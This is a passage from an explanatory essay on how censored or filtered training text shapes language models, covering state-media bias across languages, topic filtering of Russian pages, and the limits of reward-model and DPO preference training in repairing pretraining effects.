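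They also found that commercial models describe China's leaders and institutions more favourably in Chinese than in English. Across 37 countries, each home to most speakers of its language, models were more favourable to the government where the press was less free. These results are only correlations, but they held when the comparisons were repeated with newer models. Smaller languages may be more exposed to state media, which supply up to 17.8% of the web text in Uyghur, according to *The World as Viewed by 136 Countries* (2026).

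The Llama experiment measured the effect of adding propaganda, but no one has measured the effect of removing criticism, which is closer to what moderators do. Researchers could test this with O'Brien and colleagues' method by training one model on a varied collection of Chinese text and another on the same collection with all criticism of the government removed, then asking both the same questions.

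Some developers filter training text to counter the effects of state censorship. *TildeOpen LLM* (2026) describes a model for European languages whose developers filter Russian-language pages by topic. They reason that Russian law suppresses dissent on subjects such as LGBT rights, so agreement among the surviving pages is not evidence that Russians agree. Filtering by topic should catch more than blocking state media sites would, since only 12% of the matching documents in the Chinese study came from known government or news sites. Filtering makes the state's view less dominant, but it also leaves the model with less Russian text on those subjects and can't recover what the law kept people from writing.

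### What later preference training can repair

After pretraining, developers usually train a model on human preferences. People compare two answers to the same question, and a second program, the reward model, learns to score answers so that

P(people prefer A to B) = 1 / (1 + exp(r(B) − r(A)))

where r is the score. The developers then train the language model to write answers with high scores, or use a method such as DPO that learns from the pairs directly. Every pair contains an accepted and a rejected example with a label on each, which is just the contrast that retained text lacks.

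How much this helps depends on the model's earlier training. In the experiment with 4chan, DPO lowered the toxicity score by 2.5 points when the model was trained only on C4, and by 22 points when a tenth of its training text came from 4chan. The pairs taught the model which kind of answer people prefer, but they worked far better when it already had a clear representation of the kind to avoid.

Introducing the good and bad markers late in training also works less well. Korbak and colleagues trained some models normally and added the markers only for the second half or the last tenth of the text. For personal information, the average score for unwanted content was 0.0013 when the markers were present throughout, 0.0018 when they were added for the second half, and 0.0023 when they were added for the last tenth. Developers usually devote much less than a tenth of training to this stage. The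 marker experiment in *Safety Pretraining* also suggests that starting late is less effective.

The reward model can itself bring in values from pretraining, because developers usually build it from a pretrained language model. *Reward Models Inherit Value Biases from Pretraining* (2026) compares reward models built on two families of open models, Llama and Gemma, and trained on the same preference data. On questions such as "What, in one word, is the greatest thing ever?", the Llama and Gemma reward models differed in how highly they ranked words for agency, such as those about achievement and independence, and words for communion, such as those about love and belonging. The gap stopped shrinking about a third of the way through training. More preference data reduced it, but a substantial difference could remain even after very large amounts. The study covers only two values and two base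 models, which differ in more than their training text, so it can't show how much of the gap comes from filtering.

Preference data is also selected, because people can only compare the answers they are shown, and a language model usually generates those answers. Suppose a model trained on censored text produces two evasive replies to a question about the protests of 1989. The person comparing them can choose the more polite one, but neither choice gives the model any information about what happened. Training on 300 million tokens of scientific text could not easily restore knowledge of biology that had been filtered out, so a few comparisons are unlikely to restore knowledge of a censored event. In the Llama experiment, the model was trained on the scripted articles and then went through standard English-language training, but its answers in Chinese stayed more favourable to the government.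 The English-language training was not meant to correct political bias, so a targeted effort might do better.

The people who compare answers are also rarely members of the community. They can teach a model that insults are unwelcome almost everywhere, but they are unlikely to know that r/askscience removes jokes. A moderator can show the model what her own forum allows and removes by giving it the forum's rules and some past decisions when it judges a comment. The filtered models in *Deep Ignorance* could use facts they had never learned in training when a passage supplied them, and precedents improved Jev's predictions on PluRule. The removed posts therefore don't have to be in the training text, as long as the moderators have kept them.
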